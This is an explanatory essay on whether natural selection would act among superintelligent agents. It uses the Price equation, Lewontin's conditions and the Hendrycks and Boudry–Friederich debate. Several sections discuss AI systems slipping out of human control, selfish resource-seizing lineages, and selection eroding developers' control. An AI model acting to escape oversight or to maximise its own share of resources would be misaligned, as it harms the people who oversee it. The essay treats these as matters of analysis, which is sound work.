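# Whether natural selection can act among superintelligent agents

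## The dispute and the theory of selection behind it

Natural selection is the process by which some types in a population become more common than others because they survive or multiply better and pass on the traits that help them do so. Biologists developed the theory for organisms. Since at least the 1990s, writers on artificial intelligence have disagreed about whether the same process would continue among superintelligences, and whether it would lead to a future dominated by those that seize the most resources.

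A superintelligence is an artificial agent far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, including the design of its own successors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in a September 1996 mailing-list discussion of "Darwinian extropy", describing an entity much more intelligent than humans or any existing group of them. One civilisation might build many such agents, or several civilisations might each build their own. Two differences between the agents matter for the dispute, namely their preferences, which are what they ultimately want, and their capacity, which is how effectively they can take, hold and use resources for any purpose. Selection on capacity alone would leave the universe to agents with greater capacity, but if selection acted on preferences, the universe could be left to agents that want things none of the original builders intended.

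### The exchange of January 2004

Perry Metzger and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether natural selection can act among superintelligent agents in January 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about far-future technology. Metzger held that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics. He wrote that getting rid of it would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation". Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, answered that those two conditions are not enough and gave a longer list. Metzger (2004) then went through the list item by item in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*.

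| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's reply |
|---|---|
| Limited resources | Common ground: this was Metzger's own starting point. |
| Frequent death, which frees up resources | Many single-celled organisms have no appreciable limit on their life span and still evolve. Death will stay frequent anyway, especially when less prepared entities meet better prepared ones. |
| Several competing phenotypes (observable forms) with heritable characteristics | Any change at all creates several classes of competing entities. |
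| Substantial variation in those characteristics | Variation arises with time. A little is enough at the start, and even different histories of experience can give an advantage. |
| Substantial variation in reproductive fitness | Slight advantages grow into large long-term changes, like compound interest. |
| Correlation between heritable characteristics and fitness | This is crucial for organisms with DNA, but a less obvious issue for entities that design their descendants. |
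| Many generations | Breeders have changed animals astonishingly in six to twelve generations, as in Russian domestication experiments of the last century. |

Yudkowsky added that selection uses up the variation it depends on, and that intelligence optimises far faster than selection does. Metzger replied that he saw billions of species, and that companies, societies and investment strategies evolve without genes. In his view, intelligence would guide much of the design of future entities, but competition for limited resources would still temper the results.

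The replies vary in strength. Single-celled organisms show that selection can work without a fixed life span, but not that it can work without death, since cells that never age still starve and get eaten by predators. The domestication experiments show that a dozen generations can be enough when a breeder decides which animals mate. But a breeder can make the differences in reproductive success as large as he likes, and natural competition may not produce differences that large. Metzger's answer on correlation is the least satisfactory of the seven. Entities that design their descendants may well improve from one generation to the next, but if they improve because they were designed well, and not because better parents left more descendants, selection did not produce the improvement.

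Yudkowsky developed his list in an essay three years later. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, quoted Metzger's claim and objected that it was only qualitative, with no indication of how much selection pressure to expect. He also gave a figure that qualifies the point about compound interest. The chance that a new beneficial mutation ends up in the whole population is roughly twice its fitness advantage, so a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance. Most such mutations disappear by bad luck while they are still rare. (A new type that starts with many copies runs much less of this risk, and a superintelligence might well start that way.)

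The conditions in the 2007 essay are entities that replicate, substantial variation in their characteristics, substantial variation in their reproduction, a persistent correlation between the two, high-fidelity heritability over long lines of descent, and the frequent birth of a significant fraction of the breeding population, all holding through many iterations. Unlike the 2004 list, this one omits scarce resources and has frequent birth in place of frequent death. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that the conditions together yield a "noticeable amount of selection pressure", whereas in 2007 he wrote that they yield enough cumulative selection to produce complex adaptations. That is a much higher standard, and a population that doesn't meet it could still undergo a one-time sorting of the types it already contains.

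### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists have a shorter list. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve as long as all three principles hold. Each principle applies to superintelligences with a small adjustment. Variation means that members of a population differ in some trait, such as capacity or a preference. Fitness means the growth of an agent or its lineage, in copies or in resources held, relative to its rivals. A lineage is an agent together with its copies, colonies and designed successors. Heritability is the extent to which differences between parents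 reappear between their descendants.

Heritability depends on whether differences between agents are passed down, not on how accurately each agent is copied. A population of identical agents that copy themselves perfectly has no differences to pass down, so selection cannot act on it. Differences can persist even when a lineage alters its successors heavily in every round, if its rivals alter theirs in the same direction.

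Lewontin's formulation supports part of each side's argument in the 2004 exchange. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and allowed for cultural transmission, so Metzger was right that evolution does not require genes. Lewontin also denied that scarcity is essential. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if they divide at different speeds. Some selection can therefore occur without the limited resources that Metzger and Yudkowsky agreed were necessary, and without the frequent death that Yudkowsky added as a condition. Once the broth runs out, though, the strains' shares of the population can change only if some cells replace others, so Yudkowsky's condition applies again.

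A trait can also affect fitness in one setting and not in another. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues on RNA molecules that multiply with the help of an enzyme. When a chemical that inhibits copying was present, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The mutant was just as different from the original, and the difference just as heritable, in both conditions, but selection could act on it only when the inhibitor was present.

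The three conditions returned to the centre of the debate in 2023, when Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, argued that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet them and that selection will therefore tend to make the systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that the evolution of AI can satisfy the minimal definition, but object that populations satisfy it to different degrees. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they place evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals are copied and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on chance. They argue that the more intelligent agents direct the process, the less it resembles the standard Darwinian case. Whether selection occurs is therefore a separate question from how much occurs. Some selection occurs wherever Lewontin's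 conditions hold even slightly, but discussing how much requires an equation.

### The Price equation

George Price published the most general such equation in 1970. It splits the change in a population's average trait value into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. The version below follows *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012).

Sort the initial population into types and number them with the index i. Then:

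- qᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i.
- zᵢ is the value of some trait in type i. The trait can be anything measurable.
- wᵢ is the fitness of type i, and w̄ is the average fitness of the population.
- z̄ is the average trait value, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one round. A round is one cycle in which agents gain or lose resources and produce successors, the counterpart of a biological generation.
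- Δzᵢ is the difference between the average trait value of type i's descendants and the trait value of type i itself.

After the round, the descendants of type i make up a share qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the population. Frank stresses that this share covers everything descended from type i, whether or not it still resembles its ancestor. The new average minus the old one then rearranges, by simple algebra, into two sums:

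Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ

The first sum records changes in how common the ancestral types' descendants are, with trait values held at their old level. The second records changes in the trait between ancestor and descendant. In the notation of statistics the same equation reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The second term, the transmission term, is the average change in the trait between parent and descendant, weighted by the parent's fitness, where E stands for an average over the population. Frank (2011) points out in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that a parent that reproduces little adds little to the transmission term.

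The algebra also applies outside biology. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, illustrates it with a shopper who chooses among three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. She takes the best one, so the average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in her basket, and the whole gain of 0.4 is due to selection. If she first handles all the apples roughly and each loses 0.05 in quality, the selection term is still 0.4, but the transmission term is −0.05 and the average rises by 0.35.

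In his essay, Yudkowsky gives only the covariance term and notes that a correction is needed when a trait is not straightforwardly heritable. For superintelligences, this correction, the transmission term, may be larger than the covariance, because an agent that redesigns its successors changes Δz directly. If descendants improve by design, as in Metzger's remark, that improvement belongs to the transmission term and is not evidence of selection.

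#### Two types with slightly different fitness

Suppose two types of superintelligence are equally common, and the first has fitness 1.02 and the second 1.00. Let z be 1 for agents of the first type and 0 for agents of the second, so that the average of z is the first type's share, 0.5. Average fitness is 1.01. The covariance is the average of w times z, which is 0.51, minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.505. The difference is 0.005, and dividing by average fitness gives 0.00495. If all successors keep their parent's type, the transmission term is zero, so the fitter type's share rises from 50% to about 50.5% in one round.

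If the fitness gap shrinks a thousandfold, to 1.00002 against 1.00, the covariance shrinks by the same factor, and the share rises to only about 50.0005%. But the correlation between type and fitness remains perfect, because knowing an agent's type is still enough to predict its fitness exactly. Yudkowsky's essay emphasizes this distinction, using the example of an imagined tiny self-copying machine that needs 1,000 seconds to make a copy and a variant that needs 999.99999. The variant is always faster, but selection on the difference is almost nil.

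Metzger's compound interest applies even to the small gap, given time. Each round multiplies the ratio of the first type to the second by the ratio of their fitnesses. With the 2% gap, a hundred rounds bring the fitter type from 50% to about 88%. With a gap a thousand times smaller, a hundred rounds bring it only to 50.05%, and reaching 88% takes about a hundred thousand rounds. A type that leaves twice as many successors as its rival passes 98% in six rounds, roughly the speed animal breeders can achieve.

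The population's average fitness is even more sensitive to the size of the gap. *Natural Selection*, a post on the blog Fruit of Preterition, shows that when the trait is fitness itself, the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average. For two equally common types, the variance is proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap a thousand times narrower makes the gain in average fitness a million times smaller.

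Halving the heritability in the example with the 2% gap halves the fitter type's gain. Breeders express heritability as a fraction, h², between 0 and 1, and use the rule R = h²S, where S is how far the parents, weighted by their success, exceed the population average and R is how much of that excess appears in the next generation. Heritability is one half if half of each agent's successors copy its type and the other half take either type at random with even odds. The fitter type then makes up 75% of its own successors and 25% of the other type's, so a difference of 100 percentage points between parents becomes 50 between their successors. The selection term is still 0.00495, but the transmission term is now −0.002475, so the fitter type's share rises to about 50.25% instead of 50.5%.

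Over many rounds, the effect depends on what makes successors differ from their parents. If the random half always follows the same even odds, each round erases part of the earlier gains, and the fitter type levels off at about 50.5%. If the random half instead matches the current make-up of the population, the fitter type keeps advancing at half speed. Yudkowsky's example of weak heritability is the corporation. A spin-off inherits some of its parent's character, but much of that character comes from a few senior people who cannot be duplicated. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, he argues, selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations, because earlier gains have been lost. DNA, with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, can preserve an advantage for millions of generations.

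Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, and separately Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues, have dismissed the equation as a mathematical tautology that gives the illusion of a model. Frank accepts that it is true by construction but considers this useful, because the equation can separate selection from everything else without assumptions about the mechanism. He also grants that in its abstract form it does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds. This limits its use in the dispute about superintelligences, because the equation shows which quantities matter, but their values have to come from claims about what superintelligences would be like.

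### Six premises against selection

Those who doubt that selection would act among superintelligences have supplied such claims piecemeal over some twenty-five years. Put together, they come to six premises:

- **(A)** Superintelligences differ little in capacity.
- **(B)** Their preferences do not affect their success.
- **(C)** They copy themselves without error.
- **(D)** Design removes useful differences faster than selection can use them.
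- **(E)** There are few rounds and little turnover, turnover being the rate at which resources pass from existing holders to new ones.
- **(F)** They can agree to stop competing.

An argument for one premise often does not support another, and neither A nor B rules out selection on its own. If both are true, no heritable trait makes one lineage grow faster than another, and only luck can change their shares. If A is true and B is false, lineages have equal capacity, but a preference for expansion can still spread at the expense of a preference for staying at home. If B is true and A is false, preferences don't affect success, but a lineage with superior capacity still carries its preferences along as it grows, whatever they are. Preferences then covary with fitness without causing any of it. B therefore prevents selection from changing the mix of preferences only if A is also true, or if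 preferences and capacity are unrelated across the population.

An early argument for both premises comes from an exchange between Yudkowsky and Eugene Leitl on the Extropians mailing list in late 1998. Leitl expected many entities with conflicting goals, some of them trying to destroy or consume others. Yudkowsky thought at the time that goals converge at sufficiently high intelligence, because he took moral values to be objective. He also argued that even if superintelligences differ internally, there may be one best way to obtain computing power, such as expanding in all directions at the speed of light or diving into a black hole. Two incompatible methods are unlikely to yield about the same amount, so all superintelligences would choose the better one and none would outgrow the rest. This second argument supports the conclusion only if every agent wants as much computing power as it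 can get, which is an assumption about preferences.

The economist Robin Hanson had already questioned the convergence of preferences two years earlier. Dan Clemmensen had suggested that there might be one superintelligence per planetary system, and that all of them might have concluded that star travel is uneconomical. In *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, Hanson (1996) asked what plausible process would lead so many minds to give almost no weight to long-term returns. The question is fair because nearly all of them would have to share this preference. A single agent that did travel could settle the systems that the others had left empty.

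Perfect copying (C) stops new variation from arising by accident, but it preserves existing differences and so helps selection act on them. In the worked example, the fitter type gained most when every successor kept its parent's type. C would end selection only in a population that started uniform or became uniform because one type displaced the others. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Intelligence or evolution* gives the usual grounds for the premise: error-correcting codes take few resources, and a superintelligence would not want descendants with goals other than its own. The same commenter concedes that several superintelligences might start with different goals and expand as "a squabbling mess". When another reader asked for formal or empirical evidence that evolution stops mattering among sufficiently intelligent entities, the answer offered only more reasoning about codes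 and design, and most of the evidence on this subject is likewise informal reasoning.

Design (D) limits how much of the total change selection can account for. In the 2% example, if a tenth of the slower type's successors adopt the faster type's design, the share of agents with the better design rises by about 5 percentage points through imitation, compared with half a point through selection. As imitation continues, the fitness gap closes and selection on that trait stops. The slower lineage survives with the better design and its old preferences. If the design had spread through selection instead, that lineage would have lost ground, and its preferences would have become less common. The premise is strongest for capacity, because almost any agent would want a better design, but an agent has no similar reason to adopt a rival's preferences.

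Few rounds and little turnover (E) limit the total change but don't remove any of the differences that cause it. Over ten rounds, a 2% advantage raises a type's share from 50% to about 55%. If only a tenth of all resources changes hands in each round, a single round adds about 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.5. D and E are both matters of degree, and either could make selection negligible or merely slow, depending on the size of the fitness gap.

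An agreement to stop competing (F) would act directly on fitness differences. Agents with unequal capacities and preferences would keep their shares because none of them tried to take more, or because the others would prevent it. If the agreement covered every agent and held, it would be enough to stop selection without any of the other five premises. The inequalities would remain, however, and selection could act on them again if the agreement were broken.

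## What counts as selection among agents that expand instead of breeding

A superintelligence could spread across thousands of star systems without producing anything a biologist would call offspring. Whether selection can act on such agents depends partly on what "selection" means, and writers on the subject have used the word for three different processes. The first is one-off sorting, which removes some existing types, or lets others outgrow them, without adding new ones. The second is sorting that leads to a lasting change in each type's share, because the winners pass on their type or simply keep what they hold. The third is cumulative selection, which acts repeatedly on newly arising heritable differences, so that each round builds on earlier ones. Blind selection has to be cumulative to build something as intricate as an eye, but a lasting change in shares is enough to determine which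 agents end up with most of the universe.

### Stars, corporations and nanodevices

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky uses the night sky as an example of sorting. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be there when someone looks up, so the visible stars are a filtered sample. But a star that burns longer does not make later stars burn longer, because no other star copies its features. Astronomers should therefore not expect to find stars with complicated internal parts that seem designed to prolong their lives. The website Frozen Evolution calls the general pattern sorting by stability. Where structures constantly form and break up, an observer mostly sees those that form most often or disappear most slowly.

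Corporations go through a similar filter. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the survivors are more competent on average, but Yudkowsky attributes very little of a firm's complexity to this. He measures the filter's contribution in bits of information, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A cull that leaves half of the candidates supplies one bit, and a cull that leaves one in a thousand supplies about ten, because halving 1,024 candidates ten times leaves one. Specifying a firm's complex features may take hundreds of bits. In Yudkowsky's account, people supply nearly all of them by designing the firm, and selection by bankruptcy adds only a handful.

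Enlarging the population adds bits slowly, because each extra bit requires twice as many candidates. If each of a trillion stars hosted a different design and only one design survived, selection would supply about 40 bits. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) shows how much difference accumulation makes, using a combination lock with 23 letter wheels. Someone who tries one random combination per second will need about 10²⁵ years to find a particular phrase, which contains about 108 bits. If each correct letter stays in place once found, finding the same phrase takes about ten minutes, even if the letters have to come in order.

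Sorting can be repeated many times without becoming cumulative. Arthur takes an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, in which gravel falls through a series of increasingly fine sieves. The smallest grains reach the bottom after many rounds of filtering, but no grain has changed and no new kind of grain has appeared. Similarly, competition among a hundred finished designs of superintelligence could only pick out one of the hundred, however long it lasted, and that takes fewer than seven bits of information.

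Yudkowsky's third case is a nanodevice, a hypothetical machine of molecular size that builds copies of itself. Unlike corporations, which pass on their character poorly, nanodevices could copy digital instructions exactly for thousands of generations. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, has suggested encrypting the instructions so that a single changed bit scrambles all of them. A copying error would then produce a useless device instead of a slightly different one. Devices might still pass on some errors that are not in the instructions. For example, a robot arm that fails to grab one carbon atom might build another arm with the same fault. Yudkowsky expects such faults to barely affect how fast the devices copy themselves.

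The devices would also run out of matter. The visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even single-atom devices would use them all after about 266 doublings. After that, new devices could appear only where old ones broke down. Yudkowsky counts generations by the fraction of the population that is newly created, so replacing a tenth of the devices counts as a tenth of a generation. He writes that if nanodevices consumed the whole Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

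These obstacles seriously hinder cumulative selection but hinder a change in shares much less. Suppose two versions of the device start in equal numbers and one copies itself 1% faster. By the time the slower version has doubled 266 times, the faster one has doubled between two and three more times and makes up about 86% of the total. Yudkowsky allows 768 generations for a single gene with a 3% advantage to spread, so biological evolution would have achieved little in that time. The faster version now holds most of the matter and will keep it after growth stops, even though no device has died and no new adaptation has appeared.

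### Selection in a single step

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay grants that the conditions it lists may be necessary for complex structures, but argues that selection can have important results without building any. The commenter's first example is nanobots that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit switches them off. A mutation only has to break that circuit in one nanobot and its descendants for them to multiply without limit. The second example comes from Robin Hanson, who described colonists that "burn the cosmic commons", using up resources as they race outward. These colonists might gain little in complexity, but a type that was very rare at the start could still come to dominate the frontier.

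A simple example supports the objection. Suppose one agent in a million belongs to a type whose growth factor per round is twice that of the others. That type makes up half of the population after 20 rounds, and after 40 rounds only about one agent in a million belongs to any other type. Picking out one type in a million takes 20 bits of selection, which is far too few to specify an eye but enough in this example to replace nearly the whole population.

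Yudkowsky gives good reasons to doubt that blind selection would produce new abilities among superintelligences, but he does not show that their mix of preferences would stay as it was at the start. Biologists need cumulative selection to explain how eyes and wings arose without a designer. Superintelligences would already have complex abilities from their builders or predecessors, so selection would not have to create any. It could still determine which of the existing agents expands most, and the answer might depend on something as simple as whether an agent accepts a limit on its own growth.

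However, the objection holds only if the faster type exists from the beginning or a small error can produce it. Encryption would block the nanobot mutation, although another commenter doubts that builders would accept the burden of constant decryption and the loss of adaptability. Encryption would not stop a nanobot that somebody had built without the switch, and would preserve its design. The difference in growth must also be large. A type that begins as one in a million and copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000 would need about two billion doublings to reach half of the population, and the visible universe has room for only 266.

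### What the individual is

Measuring a change in shares requires deciding what to count. Cells are the obvious choice for bacteria, but other organisms may not have an obvious unit. Arthur discusses Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that covers about 40 hectares and whose trunks all grow from one root system. New trunks come up within 30 to 40 metres of older ones, and some spots suit them better than others. Pando is a population in which some members leave more successors than others if we count trunks, but one very large, growing individual if we count root systems.

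A superintelligence with colonies around many stars raises the same difficulty. Suppose two superintelligences, Alpha and Beta, begin with 100 star systems each, with one colony per system. Later Alpha holds 300 systems and Beta still holds 100. In the meantime Beta has copied Alpha's better design for interstellar probes. Alpha's success then depends on the unit:

| Unit | Alpha's type before | Alpha's type after |
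|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50% | 50% |
| Colonies | 50% | 75% |
| Probe designs, weighted by star systems | 50% | 100% |
| Preferences, weighted by star systems | 50% | 75% |

The number of agents hasn't changed, because neither has died or produced another agent. The figures for colonies and preferences agree only because every colony still wants what its founder wanted. If 100 of Alpha's 300 colonies came to want something else, the share of colonies with Alpha's preferences would fall back to 50%, though Alpha would still have 75% of all colonies.

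Half of the rise in Alpha's probe design comes from Alpha's expansion and half from Beta's decision to copy it. If the agents are the individuals, Beta's copying belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. The entire rise counts as selection if the designs are the individuals, because Beta's copying is then reproduction. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay attributes a proposal of this kind to Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, in which business plans evolve and corporations merely carry them out. Another commenter replied that ideas change too much as they pass from mind to mind, though this would hardly be a problem for a probe's digital blueprint.

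The dispute over superintelligences is about who will control resources and what they will use them for, so the most relevant unit of selection is a preference, weighted by the resources that serve it. The spread of a probe design is weak evidence about which preferences are gaining resources, because Beta can adopt a better probe without changing what it wants.

Conflicts can also arise between an agent and its colonies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, calls behaviour selfish if it helps spread an individual's information, whether or not the individual intends this. On his account, a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because its relatives in the hive share much of that information. The same would be true of a colony that spent its reserves defending its sister colonies. But if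 colonies came to differ in how much they gave, those that kept more resources for their own growth could outgrow the others. Selection among the colonies could then weaken the agent they all belonged to.

### Growth and persistence in place of reproduction

Growth can replace reproduction in the Price equation without changing the algebra. Fitness is then the number of star systems an agent holds at the end of a round divided by the number it held at the start. Alpha's fitness is 3 and Beta's is 1, for an average of 2, so Alpha's share rises from 50% to 50% × 3/2, or 75%.

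Biologists and philosophers nonetheless hesitate to treat growth as the standard case of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies, which can grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, as marginal cases. This hesitation is reasonable if the aim is to explain new adaptations. An empire that conquers its neighbours extends one set of institutions over more territory, without producing many slightly different empires for selection to act on. Expansion alone can therefore permanently change the shares of existing types, but it allows cumulative selection only if parts of the expanding agent begin to differ.

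Arthur goes further and removes both reproduction and populations from the definition. On his account, cumulative selection acts on any system that meets three conditions:

1. The system's features vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
3. The current state is about as persistent as recent ones were, so that the system retains some memory of what worked.

A change that makes the system less stable is soon replaced, while one that makes it more stable lasts longer, so the system drifts towards states that last. For example, a single combination lock with no rivals or offspring reaches the correct phrase as long as correct letters stay in place. If they change too often, the search becomes random again. Arthur also derives Lewontin's conditions as the special case in which the system is a population whose members reproduce.

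A lone superintelligence that altered itself at random and kept whichever alterations lasted would meet Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection, so by those conditions cumulative selection can occur without offspring. But a superintelligence would probably choose its alterations instead of making them at random. Arthur also counts some directed processes, including selective breeding and the training of neural networks, in which each step adjusts the network to reduce its errors. Cumulative selection in Arthur's sense therefore covers much of what others would call design.

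Persistence is also a poor substitute for growth in this dispute. An agent that settles around one star and never changes is very persistent but holds almost no resources. Arthur's process would lead towards agents that seize resources only if doing so made an agent's current state more likely to last. That is plausible where rivals are dangerous, but it requires an additional assumption about the environment.

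One of Arthur's negative examples more closely resembles several expanding civilisations. Many species arrive at once on an uninhabited island. Plants take the bare ground, insects eat the plants, mice eat the insects, and soon each species seems well suited to its place. Yet each arrived with the traits it now uses, so existing types have settled into different places and no new ones have evolved. Similarly, superintelligences that spread into empty galaxies with finished designs could each be well matched to the region they held without having evolved there.

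### Godfrey-Smith's dimensions

Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the source of the dimensions mentioned earlier, helps place such borderline cases. As Boudry and Friederich summarise it, the clearest cases of natural selection have abundant variation and very accurate but imperfect inheritance. In these cases, small changes in an individual usually have small effects on its success, and individuals reproduce through specialised parts such as egg and sperm cells. They succeed mainly because of their own features.

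Superintelligences would probably have higher fidelity of inheritance than these clear cases. As with premise C, near-perfect copying would preserve existing differences but add few new ones for cumulative selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich give the example of computer viruses, most of which spread at different rates without mutating.

The dimension of intrinsic success distinguishes success due to an agent's own traits from success due to its location. Suppose two superintelligences have equal capacity but different preferences, and one starts beside a rich cluster of galaxies while the other starts in a near-empty region. The better-placed agent ends up with ten times the other's resources, so its preferences govern ten elevenths of the total, and the covariance between preferences and success is large. But if the two agents had swapped starting places, the other agent's preferences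 would have governed that share.

This does not count as selection under the conditions set in two of the works already discussed. Arthur requires types to differ in their probability of success, not merely in their outcomes. Hendrycks, in a technical appendix, adopts a condition from Godfrey-Smith that a trait must be part of the cause of its own covariance with success. Preferences that spread only because their owner had greater capacity also fail this condition. The result for the universe would be much the same whether or not this counts as selection. Good and bad starting positions would roughly average out within each type if there were millions of agents, but not if there were two or ten, so luck alone could then give most of the universe to one set of preferences.

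The other dimensions are mostly unfavourable to cumulative selection. A population that improves by small random changes needs each step to help, but a designer can skip the steps that don't. Reproductive specialisation would depend on how an agent organised its expansion. If every colony could found new ones from its own current state, a fault or a change of mind in one colony would spread to its successors. If all colonies had to build from a single protected blueprint, changes in one colony would disappear with it, as a mutation in a skin cell does. Yudkowsky's encrypted nanodevices work the second way.

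### Hendrycks's argument and the comparison with domestication

Hendrycks uses Lewontin's conditions to predict how competition will affect AI systems. He expects them to vary because different users need different systems and because varied groups make better decisions than single systems. He expects them to retain earlier traits because developers copy, modify or imitate earlier systems, and because even systems trained from scratch reuse old data and architectures. He expects them to differ in fitness because people adopt those that are cheaper, more accurate or better at seeming useful. Hendrycks concludes that some selection is certain and that the only open question is how intense it will be. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many varied AIs or if economic or international competition is fierce.

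The weakest step is retention. The main text of the paper requires only that each version have something in common with the one before. If every developer replaced its system each year with a copy of the market leader's, each new system would closely resemble an earlier one, but no difference between the developers' systems would survive the year. The argument needs the stricter condition given in the appendix, that the variation itself must be retained.

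Boudry and Friederich mainly object to the next step, from selection to selfishness. Lewontin's definition is broad enough to include dog breeding. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and leave different numbers of puppies, but breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from mating. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks establishes selection in this broad sense and then draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection. They focus on who controls reproduction. An animal population is domesticated while humans control its reproduction and feral once they do not, and AI systems have so far been domesticated. They add that AI developers borrow freely from one another, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection between them.

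Hendrycks had anticipated part of this. He regards the contrast between natural and artificial selection as unhelpful for AI, because companies under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying became much safer despite hard competition between airlines, because passengers and regulators demanded it. They and Hendrycks disagree mostly about how free the human selectors are. In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction. In their "breeder" scenarios humans set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises in open environments. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Müller and Szathmáry's side, gives a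 reason to expect breeder scenarios to turn into ecosystem ones. Breeders of animals and plants selected traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control.

Superintelligences that no human controls lie outside the setting for which Hendrycks made his case. They have no customers, so demand for specialised agents would not keep them varied, and appearing useful would not help them spread. Their differences would have to come from their separate origins or from later changes. Retention would be easier, because an agent could deliberately preserve its design. The intensity of selection is much harder to predict, and would be close to zero if all the agents grew at almost the same rate.

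Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes. This argument also needs adjusting for expanding agents, because a software revision does not by itself count as a round of selection. If an agent rewrites itself a thousand times while it and its rivals hold the same stars, its share of resources stays the same. Differences between agents can affect their shares only when resources pass from one agent to another or agents claim new ones at different rates.

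Boudry and Friederich expect AIs beyond human control to plan their own evolution by explicit criteria, and they ask why agents far more intelligent than humans would submit to a blind and bumbling process. This argument is persuasive for a single superintelligence, which could decide which features to develop and which to discard, much as a breeder does. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why the process should be any blinder than domestication.

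The comparison to a breeder fails when there are several superintelligences, because a breeder controls the reproduction of the whole herd, while each superintelligence would control only its own successors. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources and design every successor with perfect foresight. One doubles its resources in each round and the other multiplies them by 1.8. After ten rounds the faster lineage holds about 74% of the total, and after fifty rounds it holds more than 99%. Both lineages made all their changes deliberately, but the slower one never agreed to the outcome and may have wanted the opposite. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge a similar effect in markets, where competition between companies can have results that no company intended.

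Their argument is therefore stronger on where adaptations come from than on which lineages prosper. If superintelligences design their successors, few new abilities will come from blind variation, and the process will be less Darwinian in Godfrey-Smith's sense. But selection between lineages can continue as long as they grow at different rates and pass on whatever causes the difference.

Intelligent control over reproduction can still produce aggressive agents. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders have produced fighting dogs, and that a military could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. A superintelligence that wanted as many resources as possible would have good reason to design successors that were excellent at taking them, and it would not need natural selection to do so.

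## How much superintelligences would differ in their capacity to take resources

A lineage that doubles in each round soon outgrows one that multiplies by 1.8, but superintelligences may never differ that much. According to premise A, their capacities would be so similar that none could outgrow the rest by much. The premise is easiest to assess for taking resources, as opposed to holding or using them, because speed is the main constraint on expansion into empty space, and physics limits speed.

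### The case for convergence

Because nothing can travel faster than light, agents that expand at close to light speed must fill space at nearly equal rates. An agent whose frontier advances at 99% of light speed can never meet a rival that is more than about 1% faster. The volume that an expanding agent fills grows with the cube of its speed, as in the model used in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (S. Jay Olson and Toby Ord, 2021), so even a rival at light speed would fill only about 3% more space in the same time. The limit does not ensure this similarity among slower agents. If frontiers typically advanced at half of light speed, a rival at light speed could fill eight times as much space.

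Every superintelligence can study the same laws of nature, and any that wants to expand has a reason to look for the best engine, the best shielding and the fastest factory. It is therefore natural to expect them to reach similar practical limits to technology, and so similar speeds. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson thought this reasonable to assume of most such civilisations, and he gave all of them the same speed. He also noted that a general model could include types that travel at different speeds and take different lengths of time to fully occupy a galaxy after their first probes arrive.

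If the agents did converge, selection would have little to act on even if capacity predicted success perfectly, as with the two types whose fitness differed by only 0.00002. The covariance in the Price equation is the product of three quantities:

Cov(w, z) = ρ × σ(w) × σ(z)

Here ρ is the correlation between fitness and the trait, which can be at most 1. The other two factors are standard deviations, which measure how widely fitness and the trait vary across the population. If either is tiny, so is the covariance. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky gives the example of one quantity that ranges from 0 to 9 while another ranges only from 50.0001 to 50.0009. If the first is a trait and the second is fitness, with ten equally common types and a straight-line relation between them, the average trait value rises by only about 0.000015 per round. If fitness ranged from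 40 to 60 instead, the average would rise by about 0.37.

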